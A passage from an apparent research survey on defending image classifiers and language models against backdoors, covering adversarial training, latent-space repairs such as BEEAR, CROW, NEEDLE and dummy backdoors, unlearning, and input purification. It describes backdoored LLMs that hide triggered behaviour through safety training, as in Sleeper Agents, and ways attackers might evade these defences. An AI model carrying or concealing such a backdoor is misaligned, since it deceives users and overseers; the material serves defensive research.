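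Over 20 runs, mixup reduced the ASR from 90% to 45%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 91.5%. Mixing four images at a time reduced the ASR to 5% but also lowered accuracy to 87.5%. CutMix, which is the better defence against patches, left the ASR at 75%.

Part of this protection depended on the attacker not knowing which augmentation the defender would use. When the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation, the ASR was 72% against mixup and 55% against four-way mixing. MaxUp did best against such an attacker, with an ASR of 20%. It makes several copies of each image with parts blacked out and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The network trained with MaxUp had an accuracy of 86.1%, six points below ordinary training.

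### Training on the worst change

Adversarial training applies the idea behind MaxUp more thoroughly. It searches for the most harmful change to each training image:

min over w of E[max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)].

The inner search looks for the version of x, within an allowed set B(x), that raises the loss most. The outer training then adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss on that version. B(x) usually contains every image whose pixel values differ from those of x by at most ε. This training was originally meant to protect networks from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly at test time to cause an error, even in a network without a backdoor.

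Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that training a network to resist changes to its input can make it more vulnerable to a backdoor patch. They added small patches to correctly labelled training images of the target class and compared ordinary with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | ASR, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | ASR, adversarial |
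|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 17.2% | 98.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 64.1% | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 3.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training also made attacks with a smaller trigger or less poisoned data more successful. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ASR of a one-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. With a poisoning rate of 1%, it raised the ASR of the standard patch from 15.2% to 88.9%. A training method that certifies resistance to small changes also raised the ASR on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%. A Lipschitz penalty without adversarial training lowered the ASR to 5.7% on MNIST but raised it to 75.6% on CIFAR-10.

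Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that survive small changes. The network drops the many features of natural images that are useful but fragile, and relies relatively more on a patch, which is robust and always appears with the target class. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because adversarial training also strengthened a subtler trigger that only removes the blue from a small area, raising its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

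The adversarial training objective also widens the trigger. It trains the model to give the same answer for every allowed change to each training image, including the patched ones. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, which is far too little to erase a typical patch. If the training succeeds, the trigger region therefore contains every image within 8 steps per pixel value of each patched training image.

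A wider trigger should be easier to find, and Weng's team found that adversarial training helped Neural Cleanse. They used the method to recover a complicated watermark trigger and retrain CIFAR-10 networks to ignore it. The attack success rate was then 39.3% for an ordinary network and 1.2% for an adversarially trained one. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary network had learned the trigger from wrongly labelled images and the adversarially trained network from correctly labelled ones.

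Researchers still disagree about how general the trade-off is. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), later experiments generally found that resistance to certain adversarial attacks may make models more vulnerable to backdoors. But the NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) had already suggested more narrowly that robust networks rely on different features and are therefore more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the class label.

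### Choosing changes that break the trigger

The main reply to Weng's team is that adversarial training works if the allowed changes can damage the trigger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, first repeated the experiment with larger pixel changes. As expected from the trade-off, the ASR of a patch rose with ε up to 12/255, where it reached 100%. At 16/255 the ASR fell almost to zero, but accuracy was only about 70%. A change of 16 steps should still leave a checkerboard patch visible, so erasing the patch can't fully explain the drop in ASR.

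Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, worked with a smaller trade-off. The next table compares it with random distortions against a 3×3 patch trigger. For the blended attack, which overlays a faint picture on the whole image, the table compares worst-case and random small changes to pixel values. The random changes shown are those that gave about the same accuracy as the worst-case changes.

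| Trigger | Changes during training | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Random distortion | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Patch | Worst-case distortion | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended picture | Worst-case pixel changes | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Worst-case changes probably do better because, once the network relies on a patch to answer "cat", the change that raises the loss most on a poisoned image is one that disables the patch. In the example with 1,000 poisoned images, using worst-case changes would push the removal rate from 70% towards 100%, as long as the allowed set includes such a change.

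The defender therefore has to guess the type of trigger. Spatial training left the blended attack's ASR at about 80%, and training with small pixel changes did little against patches. Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average ASR from 97.2% to 2.4% and accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, a loss of about 20 points that few developers would accept to guard against a backdoor that may not exist.

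The journal version reports that replacing a tenth of each worst-case change with a random one recovered one or two points of accuracy without weakening the defence much. Gao and colleagues also found that, with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, the combined method considerably reduced the attack success rate of a patch but didn't remove the backdoor.

The preprint tests adversarial training against an attacker who knows about it. The attack success rate stayed below 3%, but the same attack never exceeded 49% against ordinary training, so a stronger attacker might do better.

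Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a guarantee for a defender who knows the set of possible patches in advance. They consider two classes and patches that never change an image's true class. The learner trains to match every image's label under every patch in the set. A patched dog labelled "cat" then conflicts with the clean dogs, because a network that resists the patch will classify the patched dog as a dog. Given enough data, the learner either obtains a network that resists all the patches or rejects the data as corrupted because the training loss is high.

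The proof assumes that the possible networks are not too varied and that the learner can find the best one, which may take an impractical amount of computation. In trials on MNIST, the training loss did rise with the share of poisoned data. The theorem doesn't cover a trigger that replaces any input with one fixed photograph, because that would change the true class of many inputs.

For triggers of that kind, the more relevant experiment is again by Geiping and colleagues, who simulate poisoning during training. For each batch of images, their method takes three steps:

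1. It sets some images aside as stand-ins for the attacker's chosen photograph.
2. It alters the rest slightly so that training on them would make the network misclassify the stand-ins.
3. It trains the network on both groups with their original labels.

In 20 trials, the defence reduced the ASR of Witches' Brew from 90% to zero, even though the attacker knew about it. In another test, the attacker tried to give poisoned images the same latent vectors as the chosen photograph, and the defender retrained only the last layer. The defence reduced the ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6%. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the ASR to 5%, but it also reduced accuracy to 77.8%.

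Plots of the latent space suggest that the defence worked because the defended network treated the poison as label noise. It assigned poisoned images near the chosen photograph to that photograph's true class, despite their labels. This is the best evidence that invariance training can erase a learned trigger close to a single point, although it comes from small images and from attacks that depend on precise, nearly invisible changes. An attacker who inserted mislabelled copies of the photograph would pose a different problem.

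### Language models and sharper triggers

In language models, adversarial training can also make a trigger narrower. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived further training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better instead of removing it.

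"Adversarial training" here means finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. The defender supplies the right answers, whereas the image methods keep the attacker's label. If the search finds the real trigger, the training can remove the backdoor. If it finds only near misses, the model can fit the corrections by misbehaving on fewer prompts.

Correcting the bad behaviour that testers find can make a model look safer than it is. In the two-pixel picture, suppose that the trigger sits at height 0.8 and the backdoor works from 0.7 to 0.9. Testers find and correct bad behaviour at 0.72 and 0.88, and the band shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.81. The chance that a random test exposes the backdoor falls from one in five to one in fifty, but the attacker's trigger works as well as before.

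The survey reports this sharpening only in some cases, and the corrections might also weaken the behaviour itself. But a fall in bad behaviour on prompts without the trigger is poor evidence that the backdoor has gone.

Consistency training is a newer form of invariance training that teaches language models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated opinion or special text wrapped around a harmful request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions. One trains the model to answer a prompt containing the cue as it would answer the same prompt without it. The other trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. Both reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by similar amounts in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks.

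*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) likewise treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance. Its training data pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions of them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four consistency methods on sycophancy, jailbreaks and prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

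Success on these tasks doesn't show that the methods remove backdoors, because the defender knows what a flattering cue or a jailbreak looks like and can write matching prompts with and without it. Such pairs could also target a known backdoor trigger, but an unknown trigger would almost never appear in them. *CROW* (2024), a defence for backdoors in language models, doesn't need such pairs because it perturbs the model's internal vectors during fine-tuning.

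## Removing triggers in the embedding space

Defences that search for a trigger phrase, or train a model to ignore one, face an enormous number of possible phrases. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, allows about 10⁵⁴ different strings of 12 tokens. Gradients are also harder to use in this space because tokens are discrete, so a defender can't change one by a small amount. The vectors inside the model are continuous, so a defender can use gradients to shift them by any amount in any direction, and use the shift as a substitute for the unknown trigger's effect. Attackers can use continuous triggers too, as in EmbedX (2025), and Li and colleagues list embedding-space attacks among the field's open problems.

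Researchers in this area often call the latent vectors at any layer "embeddings". Most of the methods below act on middle layers rather than the embedding layer.

### One shift for every prompt

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) compared the latent vectors of prompts with and without a trigger in several backdoored models. At the ninth of 32 layers, adding the trigger moved the vectors of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Adding a single vector δ to every prompt's latent vectors should therefore have about the same effect as the trigger.

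BEEAR looks for such a vector and then trains the model to resist it. Let f(x, δ) be the model's output for a harmful request x when δ is added at the chosen layer. For each request, the defender supplies an unwanted reply h and a safe reply s. The inner search is

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N)·Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ, δ), hᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ)],

which makes the unwanted reply likely and the safe one unlikely. The outer step changes the weights θ:

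min over θ of (1/N)·Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, δ*), sᵢ) + (1/M)·Σ ℓ(f(pⱼ), qⱼ).

The pairs p and q are ordinary prompts and good answers, which keep the model useful. For the jailbreak backdoors, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The defender starts with δ at zero and adds it to the vectors of the last five tokens at layer nine.
2. With the weights fixed, the defender follows the gradient until δ makes the model begin its replies to harmful requests with "Sure".
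3. With δ fixed, the defender updates the weights until the model refuses those requests anyway.
4. The defender resets δ and repeats the process until the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, settles. The ASR can't serve as a stopping rule, because measuring it requires the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on eight models. For the first seven, the ASR is the share of 120 new harmful requests that the model did not refuse when the trigger was present. For the eighth, it is the share of 17 programming tasks on which the model wrote insecure code.

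| Trigger and how the model learned it | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end, fine-tuning | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| 2 tokens at the end, fine-tuning | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| 12 tokens at the start, fine-tuning | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| 2 tokens at the start, fine-tuning | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| 60 tokens at both ends, fine-tuning | 82.5% | 0% |
| 8 tokens, poisoned human ratings | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 8 tokens, poisoned human ratings (second model) | 95.0% | 2.5% |
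| The year 2024, mixed training data | 47% | 0% |

The last result is the weakest. It covers only 17 tasks, so a true failure rate as high as 16% could still produce no failures. The defender's examples of unwanted behaviour also came from an unused part of the attacker's collection of insecure code, and such examples are a far better hint than the word "Sure".

MT-Bench scores rose slightly in all eight models after the repair, but the backdoors had already damaged some of the models. One scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 after it, while the original Llama model could reach 6.37.

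BEEAR, which works with vectors instead of tokens, was much faster than a token-based method that Zeng and colleagues built for comparison. The token method searches for a harmful string at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also at the end and the search used the right length, the token method reduced the ASR to 6.6% in 22.7 hours, while BEEAR reduced it to 5.0% in 0.1 hours. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, the token method left the ASR at 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR.

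However, nothing in the inner search ties δ to the backdoor. The formula does not limit the length of δ, and Zeng and colleagues note the resemblance to earlier findings that a consistent signal in latent space can switch a model between harmful answers and refusals. A search in a clean model would probably find a harmful shift too. BEEAR may therefore work largely by making refusals harder to override, which helps against any backdoor that overrides them in the same way. The team warns that the method may fail if the attacker's goal, such as inserting a particular web address, is quite different from what the defender has in mind.

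### Worst-case shifts and consistent layers

Latent adversarial training gives each example its own shift and limits the shift's length. If z(x) is the latent vector of a prompt and g is the rest of the network, the objective is

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(z(x) + δ), y)].

This is adversarial training as used on images, except that the perturbation δ is applied inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) chose δ to elicit a particular harmful answer, and applied the method to backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know.

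If the training succeeds completely, the model behaves well everywhere within ε of each training prompt's vector. With ε = 1, a trigger that moves the vector by 0.8 should stop working on those prompts, but one that moves it by 3 may still work. A larger ε covers more triggers but forces the model to treat prompts with different meanings alike. Success depends on the inner search finding the worst shift, and a gradient search can easily miss a narrow region, as it does in trigger inversion.

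CROW needs no examples of harmful behaviour. It assumes that a trigger makes latent vectors turn abruptly from one layer to the next, and trains the model to turn them more gradually. In outline, it minimises

ℓ + α·(1/(K − 1))·Σ [1 − cos(zₖ, zₖ₊₁)],

where zₖ is the latent vector after layer k, K is the number of layers and α sets the strength of the penalty. A turn of 60 degrees between two layers adds 0.5 to the sum, while a turn of 10 degrees adds only 0.015. Before measuring the turns, CROW slightly changes the input embeddings in a direction that makes the layers less consistent.

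CROW had mixed results in tests by other teams. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. On Gemma 3, CROW reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the model lost 14.8% of its performance on general benchmarks and its rate of harmful answers rose by about 20 percentage points. On Qwen3, the ASR fell only from 99.1% to 63.3%.

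### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove it

Another approach is to plant a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) first fine-tunes the suspect model to answer harmful requests that contain a chosen word, "BadMagic". It then fine-tunes the model to refuse such requests, in the hope that this also disables the attacker's backdoor. Each step uses 200 examples with the dummy trigger, and the first step also includes refusals of harmful requests without it, so that the model doesn't lose the ability to refuse.

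The table compares the method with three others on Llama 3.1 8B. All three backdoors make the model answer harmful requests.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

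BEEAR succeeded against the random string, but the model's MT-Bench score fell sharply, from 5.30 to 1.59. With the dummy backdoor, the score rose to 5.44. These figures come from single runs on 99 requests. A rival team ran the test without tuning CROW or BEEAR for it, so the results may understate how well both methods work.

Some of the Shakespearean trigger's apparent attack success may have nothing to do with the backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in the style of the Bible, models that had never learned that style as a trigger failed to refuse 72% to 86% of the time. Archaic wording may get past refusals by itself, or it may garble the request so that the model doesn't recognise it.

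Stronger refusals can't fully explain the results, since fine-tuning on refusals alone did much worse. The method also worked on backdoors that put an insult at the start of the reply, where refusal plays no part. In Mistral 7B, it reduced the ASR for three such triggers from 96–100% to 3% or less. But the dummy has to produce the same kind of behaviour as the unknown backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed an insult backdoor, a jailbreak backdoor in the same model hardly weakened. They suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours, though this would take more computation and be more likely to make the model less useful.

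### Unlearning one backdoor and watching the others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied the same effect with many backdoors in one model, using six models in all. The eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a string of three unusual words.

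The team then taught a model to ignore one trigger by training it for 20 steps on ordinary text, in which 1% of passages contained the trigger followed by the passage's normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Further training alone, on text without triggers, did not suppress the French backdoor.

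The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. They still worked nearly every time after the other backdoors were unlearned, although unlearning them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a memorised sentence may rely on more of the network than a change of language or tone does.

To explain the pattern, they measured how much each unlearning run changed the output of every attention head and processing block when the prompt contained a given trigger. They defined the distance between two runs as the sum of the absolute differences between these changes. A backdoor usually survived the unlearning of another until the changes came close to those that unlearning it directly would have made. Its ASR then fell sharply. In four models, the average rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95.

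Those correlations look stronger than they are because the data include every step of each run, and every run begins with a large distance and an intact backdoor. The distance also measures only the size of each change, so two runs that push the same component equally far in opposite directions would have a distance of zero. It therefore can't show whether the backdoors share a direction. Bouger and colleagues add that all their triggers looked alike, and that the models may have learned to ignore strings of three odd words in general.

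Some transfer did occur between backdoors with different origins. In an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining, and Bouger's team added the rest later. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which the team had added, still weakened both language backdoors.

### Editing or retraining once the trigger is known

A defender who has found the trigger can measure its effect directly. Many learned backdoors also respond to fragments and variants of the trigger, which blocking the exact phrase, though simpler, would miss. NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, removes one direction from the model's latent space by editing the weights, without training. To find this direction, it subtracts the average latent vector for ordinary prompts from the average for triggered ones. It then removes the part of the difference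 that lies along the ordinary average and scales the rest to length 1 to get the direction, b.

Simply deleting b from the weights damages the model's refusals, because b overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and protects them. For each matrix W that writes into the latent space, the edit is

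W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², with u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

Here u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. The edited matrix's output has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the second coordinate controls refusal, b = (0.8, 0.6), and a layer writes the vector (3, 4). Deleting b directly turns the vector into (−0.84, 1.12), which removes most of the refusal signal. NEEDLE turns it into (−3, 4), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal coordinate at 4. NEEDLE changes the first coordinate more than direct deletion does. If b lay entirely among the refusal directions, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

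NEEDLE reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma 3 and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3. Performance on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% in both models. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with correct answers, which uses the same knowledge of the trigger, left the average ASR at about 29% in both. NEEDLE did worst against backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still worked. This fits the geometry, since such backdoors push the model along the directions that NEEDLE protects.

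In the test of an insult backdoor on Gemma, removing b without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points. The full method still raised it by about 6 points, so it only partly protects refusals.

Retraining can also work well with a known trigger. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once. Their defence first identifies the trigger in a prompt that contains it, by masking each token in turn. It then trains a copy of the model, the student, to imitate a frozen copy, the teacher. For a clean prompt x and trigger t, the loss is

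KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x with t)) + β·KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term trains the student to answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were missing. The second keeps its answers to clean prompts unchanged. The teacher still has the backdoor, but its inputs never contain the trigger, so the student has clean answers to copy.

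Using 512 clean prompts without written answers, this defence reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.01 across two attacks and four models. The average quality of ordinary answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Backdoors that bypass the model's safety training were the hardest to remove, with 4% to 5% of attacks still succeeding.

The same idea should work on a single-prompt trigger if the defender knows the prompt, though finding it is the hard part. Because the trigger is so exact, the teacher would give a clean answer to almost any rewording of the prompt.

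### Do different triggers move the model the same way?

Defences that work without knowing the trigger make strong assumptions about its effect inside the model. BEEAR assumes that a trigger shifts the embeddings of different prompts in the same direction. The dummy-backdoor method makes the stronger assumption that different triggers move the model in similar directions.

Iwahana and colleagues tested the stronger one. For a trigger t, they took the average change in the latent vector at each layer,

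Δₖ(t) = average over x of [zₖ(x with t) − zₖ(x)],

and compared the changes for two triggers by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, usually had a cosine between 0.8 and 1. An inserted string and a change of style or sentence structure reached 0.6 to 0.8.

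To test whether the triggers look alike in the later layers only because they all produce harmful answers, the team used GCG to build jailbreak strings that need no backdoor. On 16 requests where the GCG string and two backdoor triggers drew nearly the same answer, the two triggers were more similar to each other than either was to the GCG string, so similar output doesn't fully explain the shared direction. However, the model had learned both backdoors in the same round of fine-tuning, which may have led it to reuse one mechanism. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether an attacker's backdoor overlaps with a dummy planted later, although the removal results suggest that it does.

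The overlap depends on what the backdoor does. It was strong between jailbreak triggers, apparently weak between jailbreaks and insults, and too weak for other unlearning runs to remove a fixed sentence. An attacker could also try to avoid this overlap. Zeng and colleagues suggest that triggers with more separate paths through latent space might evade BEEAR, though they doubt that such backdoors would work reliably.

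An isolated trigger written into the weights would probably not share the direction at the point where the model recognises it. The neuron in a stealth edit fires only on vectors within about 5.7 degrees of the trigger prompt's vector. Suppose BEEAR adds one shift to the vectors of many prompts before they reach that neuron, and these vectors are at right angles to the trigger's. Even a shift aimed exactly at the trigger would have to be ten times as long as those vectors to bring them all within 5.7 degrees, and it would erase most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. The search is also unlikely to find such a shift, because the neuron provides no gradient while it is inactive, and a shorter shift that weakens refusals would satisfy the objective sooner.

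CROW has a similar problem. The trigger prompt may make the hidden state change direction abruptly between two layers, but CROW's penalty measures such changes on clean prompts and slight variations of them, where the neuron is inactive.

Once the neuron fires, its effect could still resemble that of an ordinary backdoor. If its output pushes the model from refusal towards compliance, later layers that BEEAR has trained to resist such a push may resist this one. But the attacker can make the push stronger, or can choose a specific false answer unrelated to refusal. The experiments on insults and fixed sentences give little reason to expect protection against such an answer. All the backdoors in these studies came from training, so whether this kind of repair can stop a stealth edit remains open.

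### Leftover backdoors or ordinary adversarial examples?

Even when a repair disables the attacker's trigger, something else might activate the backdoor. The main evidence comes from Abad and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers. They define the backdoor direction d as the average difference between the latent vectors of triggered and clean images, scaled to length 1. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, they moved the latent vectors of 100 clean images along d. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to 90% at three-fifths of the distance to the triggered vectors, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

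They then searched for new patterns that move an image the same way. For each image separately, the search changes the pixels to maximise

−ℓ(f(x), target) + β·(z(x)·d),

where no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount, between 8 and 32 steps out of 255 in the main experiments. The first term favours the attacker's class, and the second favours movement along d.

The team applied this search to networks repaired by several methods. BAN fine-tunes a network while adding harmful noise to its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes a network to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. The table shows how often the original trigger and the new patterns produced the attacker's class on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

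| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | New patterns, after BAN | Original, after NAD | New patterns, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

In a third repair, the defender knows the trigger and retrains the network on triggered images with the right labels. This reduced the success rate of most of the original triggers to close to chance, but many new patterns again worked. Abad and colleagues report a success rate of over 90% for new patterns after this repair, higher than for BAN or NAD.

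They interpret the new patterns as alternative triggers for a backdoor that the repairs left in place. But ordinary adversarial examples, which need no backdoor, could produce similar success rates. In Abad's CIFAR-10 networks with the patch backdoor, a standard search that ignored d and changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps succeeded on 98.2% of images. The team accepts that a high success rate alone doesn't prove that a pattern uses the backdoor.

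Abad and colleagues argue that the new patterns reach the backdoor because they move the latent vectors along d. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the search rewards that movement. The direction may also have little to do with the backdoor. In the network that Granziol measured, adding the trigger moved the latent vectors of images close to the target class's average. If d mostly points towards that class, any successful adversarial example should move along it too. The standard search did produce similar alignment, which Abad and colleagues take as a sign that both searches reach the backdoor.

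Another of their experiments fits the adversarial explanation better. They retrained a network on images with the new patterns and the correct labels, then tested those patterns again. In the CIFAR-10 network with the patch backdoor, the patterns still worked 97.7% of the time. If the network had learned them as a single feature, they should have been easier to unlearn, as the original patch was, whereas tailored adversarial changes have no common feature to remove.

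Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on clean networks as a control. They tested those networks only with the original triggers, which worked about as often as chance. If a repaired network keeps its backdoor, the attacker's class should be easier to reach than the other nine, and easier than in a network that was never poisoned. Before repair, a search for any wrong answer gave no sign of this, because the attacker's class was among the least common results.

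Their argument that alternative triggers must exist also assumes that the original trigger still works after most small changes. A single-point trigger fails that condition, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

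## Noise, transformations and smoothing at inference

Repairs in the embedding space require access to the model's weights. A defender who sees only the model's answers can still change each input before the model processes it, or compare the model's answers to several altered copies of the input. These defences leave the backdoor in place and try to keep inputs from triggering it.

### Shifting and shrinking images

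Li and colleagues found that a patch often fails when it moves by two or three pixels, and they based a defence called ShrinkPad on this. ShrinkPad shrinks a 32×32 image to 28×28 and places it at random in a black 32×32 frame. Only one of the 25 possible positions keeps a patch from the bottom right corner in that corner, and even then the patch is slightly smaller.

Across three attacks and two architectures on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad reduced the ASR from at least 95% to between 1.5% and 4.8%. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Shrinking the image by two pixels instead of four left the ASR at 15% to 67%. Mirroring the image reduced accuracy by less than a point and stopped two of the attacks, but had no effect on the third, whose trigger was symmetrical.

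ShrinkPad failed when Li's team made the triggers more tolerant by randomly flipping, shrinking and shifting the poisoned images before training. The ASR stayed at 91% or more in every test. The modified attack also worked on printed pictures photographed with a camera, where the original version had failed. However, its trigger is wider, which should make it easier for trigger inversion to find.

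### Repainting the image

Purification goes further and rebuilds the image with a generative model, in the hope that the new version keeps the content and loses the trigger. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, compared six defences that alter images, including their own. SemPurify works in three steps:

1. An image-tagging model extracts feature vectors and a list of tags, such as "clock" and "church".
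2. A simple transformation, such as blurring, damages any trigger.
3. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, restores the picture with the blurred version, the tags and the vectors as guides.

The table gives averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. "Recovered" is the share of triggered images that the backdoored network classifies correctly after the defence alters them.

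| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Recovered, CIFAR-10 | ASR, Imagenette | Recovered, Imagenette | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 21.9% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 58.5% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 40.3% | 45.9% | 35.7% | 44.8% | 0.2 |
| ZIP | 2.7% | 71.7% | 6.6% | 78.8% | 1.0 |
| DataElixir | 1.3% | 68.9% | 34.4% | 55.7% | 15.3 |
| SampDetox | 0.9% | 74.5% | 29.4% | 59.1% | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 1.2% | 85.0% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 0.5 |

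The averages do not show that these defences sometimes fail completely. With ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10, an ordinary patch had an ASR of 2.9%, but a patch trained with random transformations had an ASR of 91.1%. On Imagenette, ShrinkPad raised the second attack's ASR from 69.1% to 85.3%. When the trigger was faint noise over the whole Imagenette picture, DataElixir and SampDetox left the ASR at about 97%. Yu and colleagues point out that DataElixir purifies only the images its detector flags, so a triggered image that gets past the detector reaches the network unchanged. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports another attack that DataElixir only weakened, leaving an ASR of 51% to 82% on three datasets.

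ShrinkPad also reduced accuracy far more here than in the original experiments. With the ordinary patch, clean accuracy fell from 88% to 58%. The network trained with random transformations kept 91%, so a network probably has to be trained on shifted images to classify them accurately at inference.

SemPurify's low figures all come from attacks that predate it. An attacker who trained on purified images might get around it, as Li's team got around ShrinkPad.

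Purification should easily disrupt a trigger that is one complete image. SemPurify changed clean images by roughly 10 brightness steps out of 255 per value. On a 32×32 image, that is a distance of about 2.2, enough to move the image out of a trigger region with a radius of 1. But an attacker who can run the same purifier could build the backdoor around the purified version of the image, though randomness in the restoration would make this harder.

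### Paraphrasing text

The usual counterpart for text is back-translation, in which the defender translates a prompt into another language, often German, and back into English before the model answers it. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) explains that this defence assumes paraphrasing destroys the trigger but preserves the meaning of an ordinary prompt.

How well back-translation works depends on the trigger. It should remove a random string or a particular misspelling, so the stealth attacks that Sutton's team triggered with exact typing errors look especially vulnerable. A trigger such as obsessive talk about Harry Potter would survive, because a good paraphrase keeps the topic. Names can also survive if they are the same in both languages, as "James Bond" is in English and German.

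Another defence, ONION, deletes words that make a text less fluent. According to *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), it works mainly against inserted words. That paper tests ONION and back-translation, among other defences, on backdoors whose trigger lies in the model's own answers during a conversation. Rewriting only the user's messages would leave such a trigger untouched.

### Answers that are too stable

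Other defences disturb the input to detect a trigger rather than destroy it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the input with other images and flags it if the network's answer changes too little. If a photograph of a dog is blended with pictures of a truck, a ship and a frog, a normal network's confidence drops. If the photograph carries a patch that overrides everything else, a backdoored network still predicts the attacker's class with high confidence.

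STRIP blends the incoming image with N others and computes

H = −(1/N)·Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

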